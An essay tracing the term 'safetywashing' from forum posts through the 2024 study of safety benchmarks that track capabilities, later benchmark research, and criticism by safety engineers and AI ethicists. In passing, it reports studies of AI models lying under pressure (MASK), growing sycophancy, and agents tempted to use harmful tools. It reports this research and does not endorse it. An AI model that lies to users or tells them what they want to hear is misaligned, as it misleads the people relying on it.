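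Yet the paper's senior author, Hendrycks, certainly knew the word. His comment about X-risk sheets apparently went up within a day or two of Scholl's post, since he wrote it the day after his group put a forecasting paper online, and that paper dates from the end of June 2022. According to the 2024 paper's note on contributions, Hendrycks supplied the idea and made all the major decisions about framing and presentation, so the word in the title probably goes back to Scholl's post. However, Hendrycks had 11 co-authors, and by 2024 any of them could have met the word somewhere else. The lack of a citation isn't strong evidence either way, because they may have considered the word ordinary vocabulary by then, as Habryka did.

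Hendrycks's questionnaires came before Scholl's post, so he didn't need the post for the idea, though he could have taken a short name for it from Scholl.

### An easy word to invent

The best evidence that people can invent this word separately comes from construction research. Ninan and Clegg submitted *Safetywashing: The Strategic Use of Safety in the Construction Industry* (2024) to an engineering management journal in August 2023. They define the practice as promoting, marketing and branding safety "without full disclosure of negative information" to improve an organisation's image. They took that phrase from Lyon and Maxwell's definition of greenwashing, which they also quote. They list healthwashing, ethicswashing and bluewashing too, and say that nobody had yet explored the equivalent for safety in construction projects.

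Their references include neither Scholl nor the "Safewash!" paper, although that paper had appeared in a leading safety journal. They were writing a year after Scholl, so one of them could have seen the word online. But their paper is about news coverage of Indian metro lines, highways and power stations, and it shows how they got the word from the greenwashing literature. Like Scholl, they spelled it as one word, so that spelling is very weak evidence of where Ren and colleagues, who also used it, got the word.

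Eric Reicin, who heads BBB National Programs, an American body for industry self-regulation, lists carewashing, socialwashing, purplewashing and artwashing among the words derived from "greenwashing". Anyone who knew the older word and suspected somebody of showing off about safety could coin "safety-washing" the same way. That was true of O'Neill and colleagues in 2015 and of Scholl in 2022. It was also true of many people in AI ethics in 2018, which makes the recollection more believable but less important, because Scholl could have coined the term without hearing it from any of them.

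Ninan and Clegg, who invented the term separately, gave it a less negative meaning than Vaintrob did. They read 106 news articles from 2018 and 439 readers' comments on them, and found companies that declared safety a project objective, explained their safety measures, associated themselves with well-regarded pioneers or publicised their spending. Much of this resembles what Vaintrob warned about, but Ninan and Clegg thought it could do some good, because money that a company spends on safety for its image may still prevent accidents, and the publicity may make the public care more about safety. Scholl had said something similar about hotel towel signs.

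They also used the word for attempts to discredit a project by calling it unsafe. Their example is the local community that opposed the Jaitapur nuclear power plant over safety concerns. Someone who had learned the word from Scholl would be unlikely to use it this way.

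## The 2024 study of safety benchmarks that track capabilities

Ren, Basart and colleagues released *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* online in July 2024, two years after Scholl's post. They defined safetywashing as a practice in which "capability improvements are misrepresented as safety advancements". By this definition, a company is safetywashing if it presents a larger model's higher score on a truthfulness test as progress in safety when the score rose only because the model has more factual knowledge.

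Safety-washing, as the paper uses the term, doesn't require an intent to deceive. The paper argues that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety", "intentionally or not", to present gains in capabilities as gains in safety. A critic who uses the term this way doesn't have to show that a company was insincere, which is usually the hardest part of such a charge to prove. The critic does need a way to tell whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond capabilities, and the paper offers one.

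NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the paper in its 2024 track for datasets and benchmarks. The abstract in the conference proceedings describes the finding without using the title's word "safetywashing." The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, listed the paper among its research highlights that year.

### A score for capabilities

The study covered 26 chat models and 27 base models. A base model has learned to continue a text but hasn't had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. All the models had publicly available weights, and they came from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mixtral and Falcon. The newest date from the first half of 2024, and developers have long since replaced them. The authors also scored GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and found it well ahead of the rest. They left closed models out of the main analysis,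 partly because some tests need access to a model's internal probabilities.

The method has four steps:

1. Run every model on twelve capabilities tests, which cover things like school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense, and put the results in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that hard and easy tests are on the same scale.
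3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights that spreads the models out as widely as possible when the columns are added together. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

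For the chat models, the first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the twelve tests, far more than it would have if the tests had measured unrelated skills. A larger study supports treating capabilities as roughly one thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed about as well as tests of the same capability.

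The capabilities score also closely followed the amount of computation used in training, with a rank correlation of 96.5% for base models. The paper estimated this amount as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A benchmark that tracks the score therefore largely tracks how much computation the developer used.

Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Say five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety benchmark. Two models' ranks differ by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 6(2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. The paper would report this as 90%. If the benchmark ranked the five models in the opposite order, the result would be −100%.

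Ranks don't show how far apart models are. A benchmark on which the worst model scores 80.0 and the best 80.5 can have a correlation of 100%, even though a half-point gain is too small to advertise as a breakthrough. The paper deals with this by mentioning the slope of the line relating the two scores. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the authors' summary of the paper on LessWrong, where the commenter nostalgebraist objected that the slope was confusing. Once the correlation is known, nostalgebraist argued, the slope shows only how widely the scores vary, so the paper could have reported that instead. Adam Khoja, the co-author who posts as adamk, mostly agreed.

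Another commenter, shash42, asked why the study hadn't just averaged the scores on the capabilities tests. Khoja replied that the principal component gives more weight to tests that separate the models well, but an average would probably have produced much the same results.

### The results

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high capabilities correlations. The authors reversed some scores so that a higher score always means a safer model. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models scored as safer.

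| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% | 30.8% |
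| Sycophancy | Not tailoring answers to the user's views | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% |

The ETHICS result is easy to explain because the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, which is a kind of knowledge. A model that recognises what is right may still not do it. Sycophancy is a behaviour, and in these models it got worse as capabilities rose. The paper suggests this distinction between knowledge and behaviour as a rough guide, but warns against relying on it without measuring.

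BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of questions. The ambiguous ones describe two people without saying which of them did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated ones supply the missing fact, so answering them correctly takes only reading comprehension. For chat models, scores on the disambiguated questions had a 76.8% correlation with general capabilities. BBQ's creators had included these questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported the disambiguated score as a safety result for its Gemma models. This is the study's clearest example of a company presenting a capability measure as a safety result.

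The correlation for the ambiguous half is less informative because it was negative for chat models and positive for base models. With only 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation that far from zero about 6% of the time.

WMDP is a special case because a model scores better on it by answering more questions incorrectly. The Center for AI Safety developed its 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. More capable models tend to answer more questions correctly on any subject, including pathogens, so a strong negative correlation between capabilities and WMDP scores is expected. The study concluded that WMDP isn't prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the score by making a model more capable. But WMDP scores correlate with capabilities at least as strongly as TruthfulQA scores do, though in the opposite direction.

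The authors had an interest in that verdict because several of them had worked on WMDP. But they don't seem to have favored their own work, since Hendrycks was also the lead author of ETHICS, which came out badly.

As a group, tests based on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had low correlations with capabilities. Older robustness tests had higher correlations. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions chosen because they fooled the language models of the time, had a correlation of 81.5%. Both kinds of test involve someone trying to trick a model, and the authors used the contrast to argue that intuition is a poor guide to what a benchmark measures.

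Ren, Basart and colleagues directed much of this argument at alignment research. They list "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against working on various safety problems, then use a correlation to settle each dispute. They conclude that alignment theory, by which they mean abstract reasoning about how AI systems will behave, is counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research. They treat scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check, as an area where researchers repackage capabilities work as safety work. Scholl had used only one example from AI, a company, but two years later they were applying the word to alignment research.

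*Safetywashing* is a little unfair to GPQA, its main example from scalable oversight. GPQA's creators offered it as material for experiments in which human experts try to get true answers out of a system that knows more than they do. These experiments measure how much better the experts do with a given method of supervision. A model's raw score on the questions doesn't measure that, so it is no surprise that the score tracks capabilities.

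### Two ways to score calibration

The paper's best example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its record. A perfectly calibrated weather forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain sees rain on 70% of those days. Researchers commonly measure calibration with the Brier score or with the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, and a lower number is better on both. For chat models answering MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The RMS error had a correlation of only 20.1%. (The authors subtracted both measures from 1 so that higher meant better, and compared them with accuracy on the same questions instead of with the capabilities score.)

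The reason is algebraic. If c is the confidence a model gives to an answer, and p is the proportion of answers at that confidence that are right, then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

The first term is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS error. The second, the refinement term, shrinks towards zero as the model gets closer to answering everything correctly, regardless of whether its confidence is justified.

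A company could report a large improvement in the Brier score, a standard measure of calibration, after replacing a model with one that is less well calibrated. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second model is right 90% of the time but always assigns 80% confidence. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10.

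The paper acknowledges that the Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because the model's accuracy then stays roughly the same. The 20.1% correlation for RMS error is the lowest of several. It was 38.6% on medical exam questions and 47.9% on a test of physical common sense. The Brier score's correlations on those two tests were still much higher, at 83.4% and 99.2%.

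Two years later, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a newer kind of benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the score counted correct labels on safe and unsafe records equally. For the same models and answers, the correlation fell to 0.16 when the score counted only how many safe records the model labelled safe. A benchmark's correlation with capabilities therefore depends on how it is scored, and someone who wants a low correlation may be able to get it by changing the scoring.

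### Causes and recommendations

The paper gives three causes of safetywashing. The first, which it calls "safety by association," is that people assume research is about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even if different authors could have published it as ordinary capabilities work. The second is public relations. To look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching, companies report safety scores that rise with capabilities. The third is grant applications, in which researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win funding. Scholl had already warned that the money coming into alignment would reward misleading claims.

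A correlation can't show how often any of these things happens. It identifies benchmarks that people could use for safetywashing, and the paper usually describes a benchmark as "liable" or "prone" to it. To accuse someone of safetywashing, a critic would also need to find them presenting such a score as evidence of safety, as the authors did with Gemma.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" makes three recommendations. Anyone who proposes a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. Researchers should design benchmarks with low correlations. Developers should claim to have improved safety only if they have made differential safety progress, which is improvement beyond what comes with greater capabilities. For example, if a new model scores ten points higher than its predecessor on a safety benchmark, and its greater capabilities would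 typically raise the score by eight points, the differential progress is two points.

Ren, Basart and colleagues thought it would be too weak a remedy to keep the existing benchmarks and agree on norms for using them, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model. Early research on how well image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues expected that if a score was popular and easy to raise by building a better model, people would raise it that way regardless of what the benchmark's creators had asked.

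Some of the same people then built a benchmark along the lines they had recommended, described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They tried to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate if what it believes is true, and honest if it says what it believes, so a model that knows very little can still be honest. MASK first pressures a model to misstate a fact, for example by requesting a press statement for someone who would benefit from a falsehood. It then uses neutral questions about the same fact to find out what the model believes. If the model's statement contradicts its belief, MASK counts the statement as a lie.

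Among ten leading models, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training computation (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). This is good evidence that a test of knowledge can't replace a test of honesty, but weaker evidence that larger models are less honest. The MASK paper doesn't count it as a lie when a model has no consistent belief to contradict, and smaller models probably have fewer consistent beliefs, so some of their apparent honesty may be ignorance.

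Other researchers have begun to report how their own benchmarks correlate with capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an AI agent a task, a permitted tool and a harmful one, then sends it up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about things like deadlines or money to see whether it will use the harmful tool. The correlation between its scores and models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, is about 0.10. That is reassuring, but LMArena is a questionable measure of capabilities here because the 2024 paper included the same website, then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, among its alignment benchmarks. Low correlations will be easier to find if researchers can choose their own measure of capabilities.

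### Properties that improve with scale

In a forum post about their results, adamk and colleagues argued that safety problems that shrink as models become more capable will largely solve themselves, so safety researchers should leave them to people who work on capabilities and concentrate on the problems that remain. They thought this especially urgent because AI systems may one day do most AI research, and there may then be only a small computing budget for safety. The post takes its title from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which Rich Sutton argued that methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake cleverer methods that don't.

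This is sensible advice about where to spend effort, but it doesn't show that a property that improves with scale is irrelevant to safety. If a hospital uses a chatbot that invents drug doses, its patients are in danger even if next year's model will invent fewer. A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure how well the top model performs. The most capable model can rank first on a truthfulness test and still get a third of the answers wrong.

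If a new model gives fewer dangerous answers entirely because it knows more, its developer can truthfully tell customers that it is safer in that respect. The claim becomes misleading if the developer offers it as proof that the company takes safety seriously, or implies that the model is safer overall. The paper has a strong argument against calling the model safer overall, since the same increase in knowledge makes it more useful to somebody building a weapon. But the paper's recommended rule on what developers may claim would forbid the truthful claim as well.

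A benchmark's correlation with capabilities can also change as models get larger. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they had absorbed more of the misconceptions people write down, but the trend reversed with still larger models. A researcher who had calculated the correlation in 2021 could have recommended TruthfulQA as a benchmark that scale wouldn't solve. The study's researchers acknowledge this in a footnote to their post and predict that the trend for sycophancy will also reverse.

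A high correlation can even be a sign that safety research has worked. In the authors' view, the ideal is a training technique that ties safety to capabilities, so that each new model is safer by default. *The Sweet Lesson*, a later forum post, similarly argues that safety methods should improve as developers spend more computation on them. One of its examples is debate, in which AI assistants argue with each other, and a longer debate should give more assurance that they are being honest. If a method like this became standard, more capable models would score higher on honesty, and the benchmark would start to look open to safetywashing. No one could tell from the correlation alone whether the benchmark had always tested capabilities or whether researchers had solved the problem it measured.

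### Many models and one method

A capabilities correlation compares different models, whereas much safety research changes one thing about a single model. If a new training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 50 to 60 without changing its results on capabilities tests, something other than capabilities has improved. The 81.2% correlation across chat models isn't evidence against such an improvement, just as the Brier score's high correlation with accuracy doesn't make it useless for comparisons on one model. The authors would reply that people don't stick to such comparisons, which is a good reason to distrust a company's table comparing its new model with last year's, but not to dismiss a careful experiment.

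The correlations also have more than one possible explanation. In the comments on the forum post, shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and have probably had more safety training, which might explain their higher safety scores. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation could turn positive without any change to the questions. Anyone who wanted a lower correlation could also get one by choosing which models to include.

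Khoja accepted that the correlations don't show a causal or intrinsic connection, and that they depend on the choice of models and capabilities tests. He defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist. He also thought the method made most sense when applied to models trained with the same mix of techniques. An earlier draft emphasized this more. The published paper distinguishes only between chat models and base models.

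Wang and colleagues show how much a correlation can depend on which models are tested. With nine models, they found a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU and the proportion of safe R-Judge records that a model recognised as safe. With 20 models, it was 0.16. With seven models, R-Judge also seemed to conflict with AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. That correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 2024 study had 26 chat models, which is better, but several were different sizes of the same model. Eight came from the Qwen-1.5 family, so the study had fewer than 26 independent cases.

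The paper's largest correlations are too strong for this to explain, and they appear in both chat and base models. Its moderate correlations are less trustworthy.

### Low correlations and good benchmarks

A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a capabilities correlation near zero. Ren, Basart and colleagues acknowledged that the low correlations for bias tests don't establish that the tests are good. But a researcher looking for a benchmark that can't be used for safetywashing may still choose one because its correlation is low.

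*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) comes close to doing so. For one evaluation, it uses benchmarks from the 2024 study, including tests of sycophancy, bias, calibration and resistance to jailbreaks, and labels them "safetywashing-proof". The jailbreak tests clearly correlated with one another, but many of the other benchmarks had very low correlations with the rest. That isn't necessarily a fault, since they measure different things, but it does mean that some of them have little in common beyond being "safetywashing-proof".

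Weak agreement is harder to justify between benchmarks that are meant to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues grouped 39 safety benchmarks under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal, and found that benchmarks in the same group often ranked models differently. They suggest that the benchmarks' creators may understand the concepts in different ways. In some cases, benchmarks with the same kind of scoring agreed more than benchmarks on the same concept. Benchmarks could have either of these problems and still have a low correlation with capabilities.

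A model with no judgement can also outscore models that have some. The usual score for R-Judge is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 2(0.527)/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

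AgentHarm counts a model as safe if it fails to complete a harmful task, even if it tried, so a less capable model can look safer. This is the opposite of the problem that worried Ren, Basart and colleagues. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on this test but also one of the weakest on graduate-level science questions, so some of its apparent safety may have been incompetence. A developer who quoted such a score would be passing off a lack of capabilities as safety. The 2024 definition of safety-washing does not cover this, because it includes only improvements in capabilities.

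Safety benchmarks also have weaknesses that have little to do with capabilities. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 tested only for familiar risks with predetermined triggers, and 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their dividing lines.

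They also argued that a refusal rate means little without knowing how often people make the request. They suggested multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, which looks like much the same performance. After the adjustment, the second problem would come up about seven times as often as the first. (The paper's printed results for two other categories don't follow from its own formula, so the example is better as an illustration than as a measurement.)

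None of these later studies repeats the 2024 calculation on current models. They continue its work on measurement but make little use of the word "safetywashing". Wang and colleagues mention it mainly as the title of the 2024 paper and call the problem "capability confounding". Desai and colleagues summarise the 2024 findings without using the word and ask whether benchmarks are valid. Psychologists have asked that question about their own tests since at least the 1950s, and it can be asked without accusing anyone.

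The practice that Ren, Basart and colleagues objected to in the Gemma report has continued. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ still tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a new model.

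## Use by AI ethics critics and safety engineers

Scholl and Vaintrob used the term mainly to criticize companies that exaggerated their concern about dangerous AI, but Roel Dobbe applied it to people whose concern was often real. Dobbe trained as a control engineer and teaches at Delft University of Technology. In *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit*, written in November 2023, three weeks after the British government hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, he argued that AI policy had gone in the wrong direction and looked increasingly like "an effort of 'safety washing'".

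He used the term only there and in the title. He didn't define it or credit anyone with it, so he could have got it from the forums, from "greenwashing" or from somewhere else. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, dates its copy of the essay 23 November 2023. *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future*, an open letter Dobbe signed in 2025, gives the date as 22 November and refers readers to LinkedIn for the English version and to the Dutch site iBestuur for the Dutch one.

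Dobbe had made this complaint earlier in the year, before he used the term "safety-washing". He told Computable (2023), a Dutch IT magazine, that AI's developers and the companies profiting from it were hijacking the debate about its dangers. He thought then that existential dangers were too important to leave to big technology companies, but by November he wrote that only science fiction offered any proof of the superintelligence scenarios.

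### Reliable and safe

Part of the essay is about which risks were discussed at the summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had interviewed Elon Musk to learn what governments should do about AI. This alarmed Dobbe because Musk had a record of ignoring safety standards and his own safety engineers at Tesla and Twitter. He also cited Politico's reporting that billionaires with ties to effective altruism had backed policy fellows who promoted concern about existential risk inside the British and American governments. In his view, talk of future superintelligence distracts from harms and human rights violations that researchers have already documented. That may be true, but the essay doesn't show that governments would otherwise have dealt with those harms.

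Dobbe thought people had paid less attention to a second problem, that AI companies' safety methods have little to do with safety engineering. His example was training on human feedback. A company has people rank a chatbot's replies, trains a second model to predict their rankings, and adjusts the chatbot to give replies that the second model scores highly. This makes the output more acceptable and reliable.

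The reliability of one part doesn't determine whether the whole system is safe. The policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives two examples. Face recognition may work perfectly for somebody who uses it to persecute a minority. Weather models often get the forecast wrong, but planes still fly safely because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), which Dobbe co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Raters see replies out of context, and in one influential project the researchers let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Raters also tend to prefer replies that agree with them, which teaches the model to agree. That does little harm to somebody who wants praise for a birthday poem, but it could be fatal for somebody thinking of suicide.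 The paper argues that one general-purpose system is unlikely to tell such cases apart reliably, however much feedback it gets.

The essay was a little unfair in describing OpenAI's Superalignment team as relying on human feedback. OpenAI had set up the team because it expected that technique to stop working once AI systems became more capable than the people supervising them.

### The curse of flexibility

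Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and Dobbe called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. The reasoning comes from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but nothing physical stops programmers from adding features, so software can grow until nobody understands what it should and shouldn't do. Leveson called this the curse of flexibility and blamed it for many serious accidents.

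A model meant to do almost anything for anyone is an extreme case. Nobody can write down all its safety requirements, and its own developers can't fully explain how it works. Companies that build products on it know even less, because the developer won't let them look inside. Dobbe attributes the danger to this complexity, not to the model's intelligence.

Dobbe also called frontier models "unsafe-by-design", which goes further than the argument supports. If safety belongs to whole systems, a model on its own can be neither safe nor unsafe. A frontier model that drafts letters for a doctor to check might be as tolerable as a fallible weather forecast. The curse supports a narrower rule, that nobody should use such a model where they can't contain its mistakes. Dobbe comes closer to this in the 2025 brief, answering "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose AI is fundamentally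 unsafe and suggesting simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

### Peanuts and certificates

Dobbe expected that licensing or certifying frontier models would make matters worse. The risks mostly emerge when people use a model, so a certificate for the model alone would miss them and help its developer keep the details secret.

Dobbe compared OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanuts contaminated with salmonella in 2008 despite a certification system. When tests were positive, its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, told staff to retest until they got a negative result. The company also reused old negative results. Nine people died, and in 2015 a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison. Dobbe said he wouldn't be surprised if AI companies retested their models for misinformation or hate speech in the same way.

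The case is a good argument against letting a company control its own tests but a weaker one against certification, since the tests did find the salmonella and Parnell had to hide the results. Aviation, which Dobbe held up as a model, relies heavily on certificates.

The forum posts lacked a standard to hold companies to, but Dobbe's remedy, system safety, gives one to accusers who agree with him. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* had objected that nobody knows the right way to do AI safety. Dobbe thought that engineers did know a good deal about it, from decades of working out how systems could cause harm and designing the hazards out. Whether the accusation is fair then depends on whether that standard suits AI.

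### Direct uses after Dobbe

Much of the term's traceable use in this sense leads back to Dobbe. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues write that treating flawed models as "frontier" in policy "promotes safety-washing", but they cite his essay for this, and he was mainly responsible for that part of the article. Their June 2024 preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, already listed the essay in its references, a month before Ren, Basart and colleagues released their study of benchmarks. The Dutch open letter also cites the essay, for the claim that people often overlook existing safety standards, but doesn't use the term "safety-washing".

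Two other uses have no visible link to Dobbe. On a podcast hosted by Haimes and Krawczuk, Haimes called the prominent versions of AI safety "just branding and or safety washing" for better AI systems and for finer control by their owners. This combines the benchmark researchers' complaint about capabilities with a complaint about power. *We have no Science of safe AI*, a think-tank report from the International Center for Future Generations, defines safety-washing as presenting capability improvements as safety progress, almost exactly as Ren, Basart and colleagues did. It uses this definition rather than Dobbe's, although it compares AI unfavourably with nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance.

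### Nuclear risk and borrowed vocabulary

In April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, published *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. The paper sets out the engineers' complaint in more detail than Dobbe's essay but never uses the term "safety-washing". It uses "safety revisionism", "co-option" and "veneer of safety", the last of which is close to Dobbe's earlier phrase "safety veneer".

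Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, argued that engineers should estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Society, through its institutions, should decide how much of that risk to accept in return for the benefits. Starr thought that a country which let technical experts make that decision was showing signs of autocracy.

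He also described two ways of counting harm. If only the total matters, one person disabled for a year is no worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, but it is worse if the burden on each individual matters. Starr thought democracies use a mix of the two, while autocracies and armies give too much weight to the total.

For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life. His lower design target was one death a year per 100 million people, a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote converts this to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but it works out at 0.01.)

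Engineers can then turn a limit into a requirement for each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. The four standard levels range from the loosest, which allows up to one failure in every ten times the function has to act, to the strictest, which allows no more than one in 10,000.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have kept the engineers' terms and changed what they mean:

| Term | In established engineering | In AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
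|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, the environment or important assets, even when it works as intended | Making a model follow human intentions, or limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities |
| Safety case | Evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting | A basis for setting a target, or an argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe |
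| Red-teaming | A staged attack to test how well an organisation detects and responds to one | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

Khlaaf and Myers West's most specific complaint is about safety cases. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes a robustness target based on a safety case. In the older practice, a public decision about acceptable risk sets the target first, and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. AI companies also propose to argue that a model won't "strategically undermine our safety measures" or cause "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies don't quantify these claims or define "undermine" or "catastrophe".

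Khlaaf and Myers West think safety standards for AI are lowered in two steps. First, because governments haven't agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, companies decide for themselves and justify a high level by pointing to a race with China. Then general tests of capability take the place of tests for a particular use. An aviation regulator approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and would learn little from a test of vehicles in general. They think it makes equally little sense to judge a model's fitness for military command by its score on puzzles.

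Khlaaf and Myers West think the new vocabulary has made safety easier to dismiss. JD Vance, the US vice president, said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future, and that building things like reliable power plants would. They reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

The paper's evidence that the terms have changed is good, because anyone can compare the documents. Its evidence that the change has lowered safety standards is weaker. The paper warns that officials could mistake a company's "safety case" for the traditional kind and approve a dangerous system, but it gives no example of this happening. Its most serious examples come from Gaza, where the Israeli military used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Arabic, a language the models handle poorly. The military also used mobile phone data to estimate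 how many civilians were in an area, which missed children without phones. An army in a hurry might have done all this regardless of what AI companies meant by "safety".

The paper also treats AI companies and AI safety organisations as a single group that wants faster military adoption, even though some in the alignment community had been asking for a moratorium.

### Which harms count

Engineers such as Khlaaf object mainly to the methods behind a safety claim, while AI ethicists object mainly to the choice of harms it covers. Dobbe's essay makes both objections, but a reader can accept either one alone. For example, even if a company carefully analysed every hazard of a policing algorithm, an ethicist might still ask why the police should have it.

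The two concerns can also go together. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) points to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose idea of safety drew on conventional safety science and which counted discrimination among the harms to prevent.

*AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024), an essay by the computer scientist Deepak P, focuses on harm that AI does when it works as its owners want. It warns that racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and software that holds down gig workers' pay could all be called "safe AI". It also takes technology bosses' enthusiasm for AI safety as a sign that the idea doesn't threaten them. That inference is shaky, since some of them may support AI safety because they fear a catastrophe.

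In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) worried more about a broad definition of safety than a narrow one. The piece was published eight days before the date on AlgoSoc's copy of Dobbe's essay. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had just defined AI safety to cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole, and President Biden's new executive order dealt with housing, work and education alongside frontier models. This counts against the view that existential risk had crowded out everything else. But Chen feared that putting all these problems under "safety" would turn political questions into audits and reporting requirements.

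Chen takes his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless" violence by white mobs. This implied that lawful violence was acceptable, so reformers set out to modernise the police, and the prisons grew. Nobody has to be insincere for this to happen. Chen thinks AI should be safe, and he would still object if every company kept its promises, so "safety-washing" would be a poor name for what he is criticising.

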